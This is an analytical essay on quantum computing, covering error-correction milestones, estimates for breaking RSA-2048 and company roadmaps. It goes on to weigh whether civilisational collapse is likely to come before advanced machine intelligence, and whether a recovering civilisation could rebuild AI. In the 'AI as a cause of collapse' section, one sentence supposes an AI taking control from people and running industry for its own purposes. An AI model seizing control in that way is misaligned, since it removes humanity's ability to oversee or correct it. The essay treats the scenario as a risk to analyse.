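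Helios is accurate but slow. Preskill noted that trapped ions, which it uses, are orders of magnitude slower than the superconducting circuits that Google and IBM use. Neutral-atom machines are also slow, with cycles of around a millisecond, compared with around a microsecond for superconducting machines. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) compares how long different machines would take to break RSA-2048. A superconducting machine with just under a million qubits would take 2.7 days, while two compact neutral-atom designs would take at least 25 years. A neutral-atom design that runs more operations in parallel would take 97 days.

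If decoding takes longer than a cycle, unprocessed checks pile up and the calculation has to wait, so faster qubits need faster decoders. Lavasani and colleagues got their best results from a decoder too slow to use during a calculation, so they ran it afterwards. They also tried two neural networks, which took a few hundred microseconds per cycle. That is fast enough for trapped ions but hundreds of times too slow for a superconducting chip. The neural networks were also less accurate, with a Λ of 7 or 8.

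### Progress since 2024

Google showed in 2024 that adding physical qubits could make a logical qubit more reliable. Its largest logical qubit used 101 physical qubits on a chip called Willow and had an error in about 0.14% of cycles. Two years later, Helios had an error rate nearly 300 times lower with fewer physical qubits, although each of its cycles took much longer.

Sceptics such as Gil Kalai have argued that errors in quantum computers will be correlated in ways that defeat error correction. Lavasani and colleagues looked for correlations over time and found them only between neighbouring cycles, which a decoder can handle. This is evidence against the sceptics, but larger machines could still have correlations that don't show up in one logical qubit.

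Neutral-atom computers have also advanced quickly. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), a review, reports experiments with up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4. It also reports that increasing the distance reduced errors 2.14-fold, which matches Google's figure. A second review with the same main title, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), reports that the company QuEra has reduced the overhead to about two physical qubits per logical qubit, but only for storing information.

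*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a code run on Helios that stores two logical qubits in 20 physical ones, not counting any helper qubits used to check for errors. Doubling the code from ten physical qubits to 20 reduced errors 4.52-fold. With codes like these, 200 logical qubits could require far fewer than the estimated 50,000 physical ones.

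Calculating with logical qubits is harder than storing them. At distance 5, Helios made about seven errors in every 100,000 two-qubit logical operations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) says that a calculation with a million operations needs an error rate of around one in a million, about 70 times lower than Helios's. Testing two logical qubits at distance 7 would have taken 146 physical qubits, more than Helios has.

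Those tests also used only Clifford operations, a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. To run every quantum algorithm, a quantum computer needs at least one other operation, such as the T gate. According to EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Reports Lower Helios Memory Errors, Higher Qubit Use* (2026), researchers still have to show that a separate process required for universal computation improves as protection increases.

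### The 70 qubits that were not error-corrected

News reports can make the field look further ahead than it is. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reported on 3 December that IBM and the University of Chicago had used 70 "error corrected logical qubits" for a calculation that would take ordinary supercomputers years. Both parts of that description are wrong.

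*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents the original research. The method detects errors but doesn't correct them. A few extra qubits run checks during the calculation, and the researchers discard every run in which a check finds an error. The current version of the paper describes 64 qubits protected by 12 check qubits, which is too little redundancy to identify what needs repair.

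Martiel and colleagues kept only about one run in 2,600, which made the remaining errors about ten times rarer. They could discard so many runs because each one is very short. But error detection can't scale indefinitely, as they acknowledge. If a calculation twice as long had to pass two such sets of checks, only about one run in seven million would survive.

The claim about supercomputers failed even sooner. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM and the university announced the 70-qubit result on 30 July 2026. The qubits were arranged in a line, which made the circuit easier to simulate, and other researchers soon reproduced the calculation using about 159 hours of Nvidia H100 time. Martiel and colleagues then arranged 64 qubits in a ring to block that method.

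Qiu and colleagues also simulated the ring, using eight graphics processors. The simulation took 864 seconds to produce as many samples as the quantum computer produced in 870. Fidelity measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one, where 1 is perfect. The simulation's fidelity was at least 0.908, while the experiment's was only shown to be at least 0.349.

The checks helped make the simulation possible. T gates make such a circuit hard to simulate, but the researchers could put them only where they wouldn't disturb the checks. Most of those places were late in the circuit, where a T gate adds little difficulty. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers. Qiu and colleagues don't think every checked circuit has this weakness, so a future experiment could avoid it.

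### What companies have promised

IBM has the most detailed public plan. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* (2026) describes Starling, a machine that should run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits. It would occupy about 12 refrigerated modules, and IBM connected the first two in August 2026. In November the company said its decoder's performance was consistent with what Starling will need. The next big test is Cockatoo, due in 2027, which should show whether decoding keeps up as the number of qubits grows. Blue Jay, a later machine, would have 2,000 logical qubits.

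Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing* that QuEra and Amazon's cloud company, AWS, plan to offer a fault-tolerant quantum computer over the internet earlier, by 2028. "Fault-tolerant" doesn't specify a size, so they could meet this target with a machine much smaller than Starling.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is checking such plans independently. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative aims to determine whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer that is worth more than it costs. Companies first describe a concept, then produce a development plan, and in the final stage let government experts test whether the design can be built and will work. Edwards (2026) reports in *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered that stage in October 2026, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum.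 IonQ's agreement runs through 2029 and is worth up to $300 million, if the government continues to fund it.

The six companies are building five or six quite different kinds of qubit, so one technical failure wouldn't stop them all. But reaching the final stage doesn't mean a company has the best hardware today. DARPA lists Quantinuum and QuEra in the second stage and Google in the first, although all three have produced leading results in error correction.

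Past targets suggest that adding qubits is easier to plan than making them useful. In 2020 IBM promised a chip with more than 1,000 physical qubits by 2023, and it delivered one with 1,121. It later promised a 4,158-qubit system for 2025, but dropped that goal to concentrate on error correction. Google's researchers hoped to outperform ordinary computers on some task by the end of 2017, and announced in 2019 that they had. They estimated that their 200-second calculation would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. Qiu and colleagues recount that better methods for ordinary computers eventually produced more accurate results in less time than the quantum experiment.

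### Forecasts from outside the companies

DARPA thinks it "more likely than not" that at least one company will build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. It reasons that the companies face different obstacles, so their failures should be partly independent. If each of the six companies in the final stage had a 15% chance and their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 62%. But their prospects are linked, because they all depend on fast decoding and continued investment.

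The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, surveys experts about a more specific machine, one that can break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. In its 2024 survey, 32 experts each chose a probability band for the chance that such a machine would exist within ten years. The average was 19% using the lower end of each band and 34% using the upper end. These answers are already dated, because estimates of the size of the machine required have fallen sharply since then.

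*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would require 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a far lower figure because it assumes a special superconducting qubit in which one of the two basic kinds of error never happens.

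| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | About 23,000 cat qubits | 3.1 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 (smaller machine) | 997,000 | 2.7 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 (faster machine) | 3.2 million | 16 hours |

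The longer trend is just as steep. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) notes that the estimated number of physical qubits needed fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025. That is a halving every 18 months, as fast as Moore's law at its fastest, though all of the reduction came from theoretical work.

Only part of this progress would apply to AI. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of logical qubits in Gidney's estimates fell from 6,189 to 1,399, mainly because of a method for doing the arithmetic of factoring approximately. The average number of physical qubits per logical qubit, including those used for supporting tasks, fell from about 3,200 to about 700. This second drop came from storing idle qubits more densely and from a way to run operations such as T gates that uses fewer resources, both of which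 would help with other algorithms.

An online comment from 2014 shows how uncertain all these dates are. The writer, who had run algorithms on an early commercial quantum device, said "with fair certainty" that nothing like a fully entangled 512-qubit computer would exist for at least 20 years, and personally bet on more than 50. The writer added that "all progress has stalled." IBM passed 512 physical qubits only nine years later, but nobody has come close to 512 logical qubits, so by that count the forecast could still prove right. The 20-year minimum will have held if IBM builds Starling on time and Blue Jay takes until 2035.

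The commenter also treated 512 qubits as enough to break "the basic RSA algorithm", while Gidney estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take nearly three times as many logical qubits. So even someone with practical experience was unsure how many qubits would be needed and when anyone would reach that number.

### Which would come first

The 2014 writer expected human-level AI by 2064 and doubted that quantum computers would arrive in time to affect its development. Both are now expected sooner, but it isn't clear which will come first. If the surveys that predict human-level AI around 2047 to 2050 are right, companies will have about 20 years after Starling's target date to build a much larger quantum computer. If recent trends in AI continue, AI could match skilled people at nearly all mental work before anyone has 2,000 logical qubits.

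The first useful quantum computers would do little for AI in any case. Starling would have enough logical qubits for the memory-saving method of Zhao and colleagues, which needs fewer than 60. But it would be limited to 100 million operations, so even at one operation per example it could process at most 100 million examples in one run. The largest language datasets contain about 100,000 times as many tokens. Starling would also fall well short of breaking RSA-2048. In Sharma and Lau's designs, one run of the quantum calculation takes at least 148 million Toffolis, three-qubit operations that are among the most resource-intensive steps on an error-corrected machine. The design with that minimum needs 2,050 logical qubits.

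None of these plans would come close to closing the 10¹³-fold gap in price that Gundlach and colleagues estimated between quantum computers and AI chips. If machine intelligence does require quantum computers, it would need much larger and faster ones than these plans describe, so the dates 2028, 2029 and 2033 are not forecasts of when it will arrive.

### AI as a builder of quantum computers

AI on ordinary chips is helping to build quantum computers. Google's AlphaQubit, the neural-network decoder that Spiropulu and Neven praised, appeared in 2024. On data from an older Google chip, it made 6% fewer errors than a very accurate but slow decoder and 30% fewer than a faster one, but it was too slow to correct errors on a superconducting chip as they happened. Lavasani and colleagues trained neural networks for Helios entirely on simulated data, and these are fast enough for that machine. The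 2.14-fold improvement with neutral atoms also relied on machine learning to decode errors and account for lost atoms.

AI is also reducing the number of operations that quantum algorithms need. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues used large language models to search for better ways to arrange the calculation, with automatic checks to reject circuits that gave wrong results. Their design needs fewer than one billion Toffoli gates, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's 2025 design, although it uses more logical qubits and they counted operations somewhat differently.

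Sharma and Lau developed their circuits with a team of AI agents. Gidney's method repeats a calculation for thousands of small prime numbers, and for each prime the computer looks up an entry in a table. Sharma and Lau noticed that all the primes use the same address, even though their tables differ. In their example, finding an address takes 120 Toffoli gates, so eight separate lookups take 960. If eight tables are joined, the computer can find the address once and read all eight entries.

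With 1,450 logical qubits, this and other changes roughly halved the number of Toffoli gates, from 5.88 billion to 2.99 billion when counted the same way. But the estimated running time fell only from 3.1 days to 2.7, because looking up data and moving it around also take time. AI agents have helped with checking as well as design. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes agents that formalised Shor's attack on RSA-2048 so that a computer could verify the reasoning.

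Better software can't replace better hardware, however. Lavasani and colleagues estimate that 43% of the error affecting Helios's logical qubits comes from two-qubit operations, 36% from qubits losing information (mostly while the machine moves its ions), and 13% from measurements that disturb neighbouring qubits. Reducing these errors takes new lasers, traps and experiments, which AI can help to plan but can't replace. Some faults are in the software, though. Unusual patterns in the error checks revealed that Helios was tracking the phase of some qubits inaccurately, which a software change fixed.

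An AI that matched skilled people at nearly all mental work could take over much of the design, programming and analysis needed to build large quantum computers. Advanced machine intelligence might then lead to large quantum computers sooner, whereas the necessity claim implies that the quantum computers must come first.

AI could also make quantum computers less valuable by learning to predict the behaviour of molecules and materials on ordinary chips. Preskill raised this possibility in his talk, but said that, for now, AI has too little training data on the hardest materials.

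## How likely a collapse is before advanced machine intelligence

The chance that civilisation collapses before advanced machine intelligence arrives depends on how many years away machine intelligence is and on the risk of collapse in each of those years. Forecasters have studied the timing far more than the risk. Their risk estimates usually cover mass death or extinction rather than the loss of states, industry and trade, so we have to convert them into estimates of collapse.

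### What forecasters have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which today would be over 800 million. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%.

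Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. The organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's findings on AI with the institute. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. They may have better judgement in general, but superforecasters are a fairly small community and may simply know what their colleagues think.

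In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. MichaelA notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord's term covers extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. A collapse that lasted three centuries and then gave way to a new industrial age wouldn't count, so Ord's estimate excludes the kind of collapse that the successor claim requires.

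Estimates of the risk from nuclear war depend heavily on the definition of collapse. Ord gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, while the tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The second figure is 40 times the first, but the two are compatible because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. Ord (2024) says in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk of nuclear war has grown since his book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a potential new arms race. The tournament took place after the invasion, so its forecasters had taken the invasion into account.

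In an older survey, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) collected guesses from people at a conference on such risks in Oxford. The median estimates were a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people before 2100, 30% for all wars together, and 10% for a single engineered pandemic. The median for extinction was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most.

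One of the survey's milder forecasts has probably come true. Respondents gave a 60% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people, and Covid-19 did so in its first year, if the virus had a natural origin. That is weak evidence of how well they judged events a thousand times as deadly.

Estimates of the probability of collapse itself are rare. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions a 1 in 2 chance that civilisation will collapse by the end of the century, without saying whose estimate it is. It probably comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that our civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. This was his personal judgement, and others have since quoted it as an estimate of extinction, which is a different claim.

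We can compare these figures by converting each one into a constant annual hazard rate. A probability p over T years corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Who, and when | Event | Deadline | Probability | Hazard a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 9% | 0.12% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
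| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same, because of nuclear weapons | 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Nuclear wars kill at least a billion | 2100 | 10% | 0.11% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | All wars together kill at least a billion | 2100 | 30% | 0.39% |
| Ord, 2020 | Humanity permanently loses its potential | About 2120 | 17% | 0.18% |
| Rees, 2003 | Our civilisation doesn't survive | 2100 | 50% or more | 0.7% or more |

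A death toll is an imperfect measure of collapse. A pandemic that killed 12% of people evenly across the world would be the worst disaster in history, but it might leave most power stations, factories and universities with enough staff to keep going. Governments and trade could also break down over several decades without a tenth of humanity dying within any five-year period. Collapse is probably less likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years, because it requires most of the world to lose its advanced industry for a generation. Nuclear war is the most likely exception, because the countries that have nuclear weapons or are protected by an ally's make nearly all advanced chips.

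The estimates of extinction from AI are even less certain than these. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. That objection is stronger for the AI figures than for the nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons exist and people have come close to using them. But it would be a mistake to treat any one row of the table as the answer.

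Two hazard rates cover most of the range. The lower, 0.105% a year, gives a 10% chance of collapse per century, close to the superforecasters' figure. The higher, 1% a year, gives a 63% chance per century, somewhat more pessimistic than Rees's estimate.

### Past collapses as a base rate

We could also estimate the hazard rate from how often civilisations have fallen. The states in Kemp's database lasted 326 years on average, so roughly 0.3% of them ended each year. That is close to the experts' figure for a catastrophe, but the match is a coincidence, because most of those states ended without a societal collapse and all the collapses were regional.

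To turn a regional rate into a global one, we need to know how closely collapse in one region is linked to collapse in others. Suppose the world has ten regions and each has a 0.3% chance of collapsing in any year. Each then has about a 9% chance of collapsing within 30 years. The chance that all ten collapse in the same 30 years is about 3 in 100 billion if the regions are independent, and about 9% if they can only collapse together. The global rate therefore depends mostly on how strong the links are, and we can't determine that from the historical record because no earlier economy was global.

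The nearest precedent is probably the end of the Bronze Age, around 1200 BC, when the Hittite empire, the Mycenaean palaces of Greece and the trading port of Ugarit all fell within a few decades. They had depended on one another for metals and other goods, and their collapse shows that connected states can fall together. But Egypt and Assyria survived in weaker form, and China had too little contact with the region to be affected.

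Alternatively, we can treat the industrial world as a single case, which has lasted about 200 years without a global collapse. By a standard rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n years, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n a year, which here is 1.5%. Every rate in the table is below that, so this test rules out none of them.

We can learn slightly more from the years since 1945, because for most of that time a nuclear war could have brought civilisation down. The chance of getting through 81 years without a collapse is 44% at a hazard of 1% a year and 92% at 0.105%. Our survival so far is therefore about twice as likely at the lower rate, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about a third.

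*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* is more pessimistic about such evidence. It argues that another year without a catastrophe can't help us choose between a model in which the world is heading for disaster and one in which it is safe, because both predict the same history up to now. This is right about new dangers, such as an engineered disease that nobody could have made before, but too strong for nuclear war, because eight decades without one are evidence against a model in which such a war is likely every year.

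### A race between two hazards

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a website that forecast AI and, unlike most surveys of AI dates, took disasters into account. Visitors drew their own probability curves for how long Moore's law would last, how much computing power it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption was. The site then combined the curves into a forecast for AI. Many visitors found that the course of events they thought most likely had a probability of less than half.

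A much simpler version needs only two numbers. Let a be the hazard rate for the arrival of advanced machine intelligence, and let c be the hazard rate for collapse. If both stay constant and neither affects the other, the chance that neither event has happened after t years is e^(−(a + c)t). Multiplying this by c gives the rate at which collapse comes first at time t, and adding that up over all future times gives

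P(collapse comes first) = c/(a + c).

Surveys usually report a median date, and a median m years away corresponds to a = 0.693/m. In the surveys of researchers and superforecasters, the median date for human-level AI is around 2047, which is 21 years away and gives a ≈ 0.033. Others expect it much sooner. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes how the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from about 50 years away to about five within five years. A median of five years gives a ≈ 0.139.

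| Median wait for AI | Collapse hazard of 0.105% a year | Collapse hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 3% | 23% |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 7% |

So even at the higher hazard, AI probably comes first. Collapse would be more likely to come first only if c exceeded a. With a median of 21 years until AI, c would have to be above 3.3% a year, or at least a 96% chance of collapse per century, which is far higher than any of the estimates above.

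The calculation is crude, but its assumption of the same risk of collapse every year seems to roughly fit the superforecasters' forecasts. They put the total risk of catastrophe at 0.85% by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100, which works out at about 0.10% a year up to 2030, 0.15% from then until 2050, and 0.11% after that.

A constant hazard for AI is harder to defend, because it implies a 10% chance that AI arrives within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 70. But assuming that AI will arrive in exactly 21 years lowers the chance of a collapse first only from 3% to 2% at the low hazard and from 23% to 19% at the high one.

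The possibility of a very long wait matters more. When the annual hazard c is low, the chance that collapse comes first is roughly c times the average wait, and a small chance of a very long wait can raise the average a lot without changing the median much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI developers hit an obstacle that takes 200 years to overcome, and otherwise the 21-year median holds. The chance that collapse comes first then doubles to about 6% at the low hazard and rises to 36% at the high one. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2047 median assumes that AI arrives this century, so it leaves out waits this long.

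We also don't know which hazard rate is right. Someone who gives 90% to the low rate and 10% to the high one should put the probability that collapse comes first at about 5%, with nearly half of that coming from the high rate. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much weight one gives to the minority of experts who think civilisation is in great danger.

### If AI has to wait for quantum computers

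The figures so far assume that ordinary computers are enough. If machine intelligence needs quantum computers, there is a period at the start when AI can't arrive but a collapse can. Suppose suitable machines are 30 years away. That takes us to 2056, when Spiropulu and Neven expect AI to have become "Quantum AI". The chance of a collapse during a wait of T years is

1 − e^(−cT),

which for 30 years is 3% at the low hazard and 26% at the high one.

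That would be the whole risk if researchers needed only the hardware. They would probably also need time to learn how to use it, since nobody has written the quantum algorithm that the necessity claim requires. The table includes this further wait, again assuming a constant hazard.

| What happens after the 30 years | Collapse hazard of 0.105% a year | Collapse hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
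| AI arrives at once | 3% | 26% |
| AI takes a median of 5 more years | 4% | 31% |
| AI takes a median of 21 more years | 6% | 43% |

A quantum delay therefore makes collapse roughly twice as likely to come before AI if the median arrival time for AI would otherwise be 21 years, and four or five times as likely if AI would otherwise arrive in about five years. But in every case the probability that collapse comes first stays below 50%. Even with the 30-year delay added to the 21-year median, the risk of collapse would have to be above about 1.2% a year, or 71% a century, for collapse to be more likely than AI to come first.

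The delay could also be much shorter. If suitable quantum computers arrived in ten years, the risk of collapse before then would be about 1% at the low hazard and 10% at the high one. The first useful quantum computers may well exist by then, but the 10¹³-fold price gap between quantum computers and AI chips makes ten years optimistic for one that could run a whole AI.

The effect of the quantum delay has to be weighted by the chance that machine intelligence requires quantum computing. If that chance is 5%, the delay raises the overall chance of a collapse before AI from 3.1% to 3.2% at the low hazard and from 23% to 24% at the high one. Believing that collapse is fairly likely therefore changes the estimate far more than believing that quantum computers might be necessary. Some of the tournament's teams mentioned quantum computing when they discussed AI dates, but they listed it as something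 that might speed AI up.

### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include both disasters and technical progress in their forecast of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Each of their ten probabilities assumes the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
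| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays that AI itself causes don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1.1%, and those of the last five to about 38%. War, pandemic and depression make up three of the ten steps, but removing them raises the forecast only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The forecast is low almost entirely because of the technical steps, especially the 16% for running costs.

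The 40% chance that war, a pandemic or a depression delays AI between 2023 and 2043 is equivalent to a hazard of about 2.6% a year, of which war accounts for 1.8 percentage points. This total rate is more than twice the high estimate for collapse, but it covers much milder events.

The 40% also depends on how long AI takes to arrive. If AI were five years away, the same hazard of 2.6% a year would give only a 12% chance of a derailment before then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get a high figure partly because they consider a world in which AI takes until about 2043.

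Each factor is open to question. The war figure relies heavily on Taiwan's importance to chip-making. But that step assumes chip production has already grown massively, and much of the new production would presumably be outside Taiwan. When a critic pointed this out, one of the two forecasters agreed that their figure might be too high because they had been thinking of today's factories. The 10% for a pandemic would require one much worse than Covid-19, since AI advanced quickly through 2020 and 2021. As for a depression, another critic looked at model sizes, chess programs and research output after past financial crises and saw no slowdown.

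The forecast also includes only surprises that slow AI down. The same critic who raised the Taiwan problem proposed three that could speed it up: an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that increases funding for the field. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world on course for transformative AGI by 2043, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to more than 14%. Five percent is probably too high, because a world decades behind schedule would need a very large acceleration. But even 1% for each would raise the forecast to about 3%.

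In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects more generally to estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made about 2% overall. After Trump had passed the first four, this reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

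Yudkowsky blames three habits. First, people fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier stages had all succeeded. A candidate who has won four stages is evidently stronger than anyone thought, so he should be the favourite in the fifth. Second, they treat a stage as essential when the outcome could happen without it. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. If ten steps each have a true probability of 80%, the chance that all succeed is 11%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 60% gets 0.6%.

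The method is sound. The chance that ten things all happen is the product of their probabilities, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier events having happened. One person who replied to Yudkowsky had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, and recalled that the best forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also knew about the objection and tried to guard against it. But their result is very sensitive to small, consistent errors, and the Taiwan example shows they made at least one.

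The same errors can exaggerate the danger of collapse. TFD, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a reverse version of the fallacy, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome and overestimates the probability of each. Suppose civilisation could collapse this century in ten independent ways, each with a true probability of 1%. The total probability is just under 10%, but a forecaster who feels that 1% is too confident and gives each route 5% will get 40%. Reluctance to use small numbers can therefore lead a single forecast to understate the chance of AI and overstate the chance of disaster.

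### AI as a cause of collapse

The formula c/(a + c) assumes that progress in AI does not affect the risk of collapse, but most people who estimate these risks think it does. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports Metaculus forecasts from July 2023 of what would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. Forecasters gave AI a 41% chance, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change or attempts to control the climate 5%, and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109%, which is possible because different groups answered each question and nobody reconciled the answers.

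We should exclude from c the disasters that only advanced AI could cause, because those would come after it. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9%, including 2% from AI. Removing AI's share leaves about 7%, or a hazard of 0.09% a year. If the median time to advanced AI is 21 years, the chance that collapse comes first falls slightly, from 3.5% to 2.7%.

Excluding catastrophes caused by AI lowers the experts' estimate much more than the superforecasters'. The experts' median for all catastrophes was 20%, and the AI specialists' median for a catastrophe from AI was 12%. Subtracting the second from the first leaves about 8%, almost the same as for the superforecasters, though this is rough because the two medians come from different sets of people. With this lower figure, the chance of a collapse before AI falls from 8% to about 3%. So much of the experts'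 extra pessimism seems to be about what AI will do once it exists, which doesn't support the claim that civilisation will collapse first.

The superforecasters' figures for AI may also be out of date. In a follow-up survey, some of them gave a median estimate of 0.225% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but 1% if cheap AI that could fully replace human labour existed by 2070. A person who gave both figures would have to think such AI less than 23% likely by 2070, because a higher likelihood would push the overall chance of extinction above 0.225%. Medians needn't fit together so exactly, but the gap suggests that many participants in 2022 thought AI of this kind was a distant prospect. Forecasters who now expect it sooner may have to raise their estimates of the danger.

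AI could contribute to a collapse before advanced machine intelligence arrives. A weaker system could help a small group design a pathogen, or give a false warning of a missile attack. Fear of AI could also start a war. If one nuclear power believed that a rival was about to gain permanent military superiority through AI, it might attack the rival's data centres, and the war could spread. A collapse caused in any of these ways would make the collapse claim true, and all of them become more likely as AI improves. But AI could also reduce other dangers, for example by speeding up vaccine design, so its overall effect could be to raise or lower c before advanced AI arrives.

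The race between a and c doesn't cover every outcome. An AI that took control from people might keep the power stations and chip factories running for its own purposes. That could be as bad for humanity as a collapse, and Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe, but industry and advanced technology would survive.

The link between AI progress and danger matters most for short timelines. If the yearly hazard is constant, a shorter wait always means less risk of collapse before AI. But a rush to build AI within five years could make each of those years more dangerous than a year of slower progress. At the low hazard, the probability of collapse during a fixed 21-year wait is about 2%, while five years at ten times that hazard would carry a risk of 5%. Because 21 years is 4.2 times as long as five, civilisation is more likely to collapse before a quick arrival than before a slow one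 if racing makes each year more than about four times as dangerous.

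## Whether a civilisation recovering from collapse could build machine intelligence

If civilisation collapses before advanced machine intelligence arrives, a later civilisation might still build it. Vinge imagined civilisation falling and recovering many times. But to build AI, the survivors' descendants would have to feed large cities, restore heavy industry and then rebuild the most complicated factories ever run.

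How much survivors would have to rebuild depends on the disaster. A pandemic could kill most people and leave their machines intact, while a nuclear war would destroy many chip factories. In a milder collapse, some countries might keep their steelworks and engineers. Most research on recovery considers worse cases, in which people return to farming by hand or even to hunting and gathering.

### Keeping the old machines running

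A data centre usually has enough diesel to run for a day or two after the grid fails, after which survivors would need another source of power. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse in 2019 and 2020, describes a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator. It produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 5.7 kilowatts. A server with eight H100 chips can run a large language model and draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the windmill could power it a little over half the time. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would need more than 20,000 such windmills. A small model on a laptop needs only a solar panel or two, and existing panels should keep working for decades.

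The chips might not last that long. Meta published failure figures from training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faulty chip memory another 72 times. At that rate, about 9% of chips would fail each year. If N₀ chips survived the collapse, the number still working after t years would be

N = N₀ × e^(−0.09t).

Half of the chips would fail within eight years. Out of a million, about 67,000 would still work after 30 years and about 120 after a century.

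Some of the failures Meta counted were probably temporary, and training works chips harder than occasional use does. Chips would last longer if survivors kept them switched off in a cool, dry room, and dead servers would supply spare fans and power supplies. But old chips fail more often than new ones, so the formula may overestimate how many would still work after a century.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so copies on computers all over the world would survive a collapse. Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. But drives fail, so somebody would have to keep moving the files to working ones.

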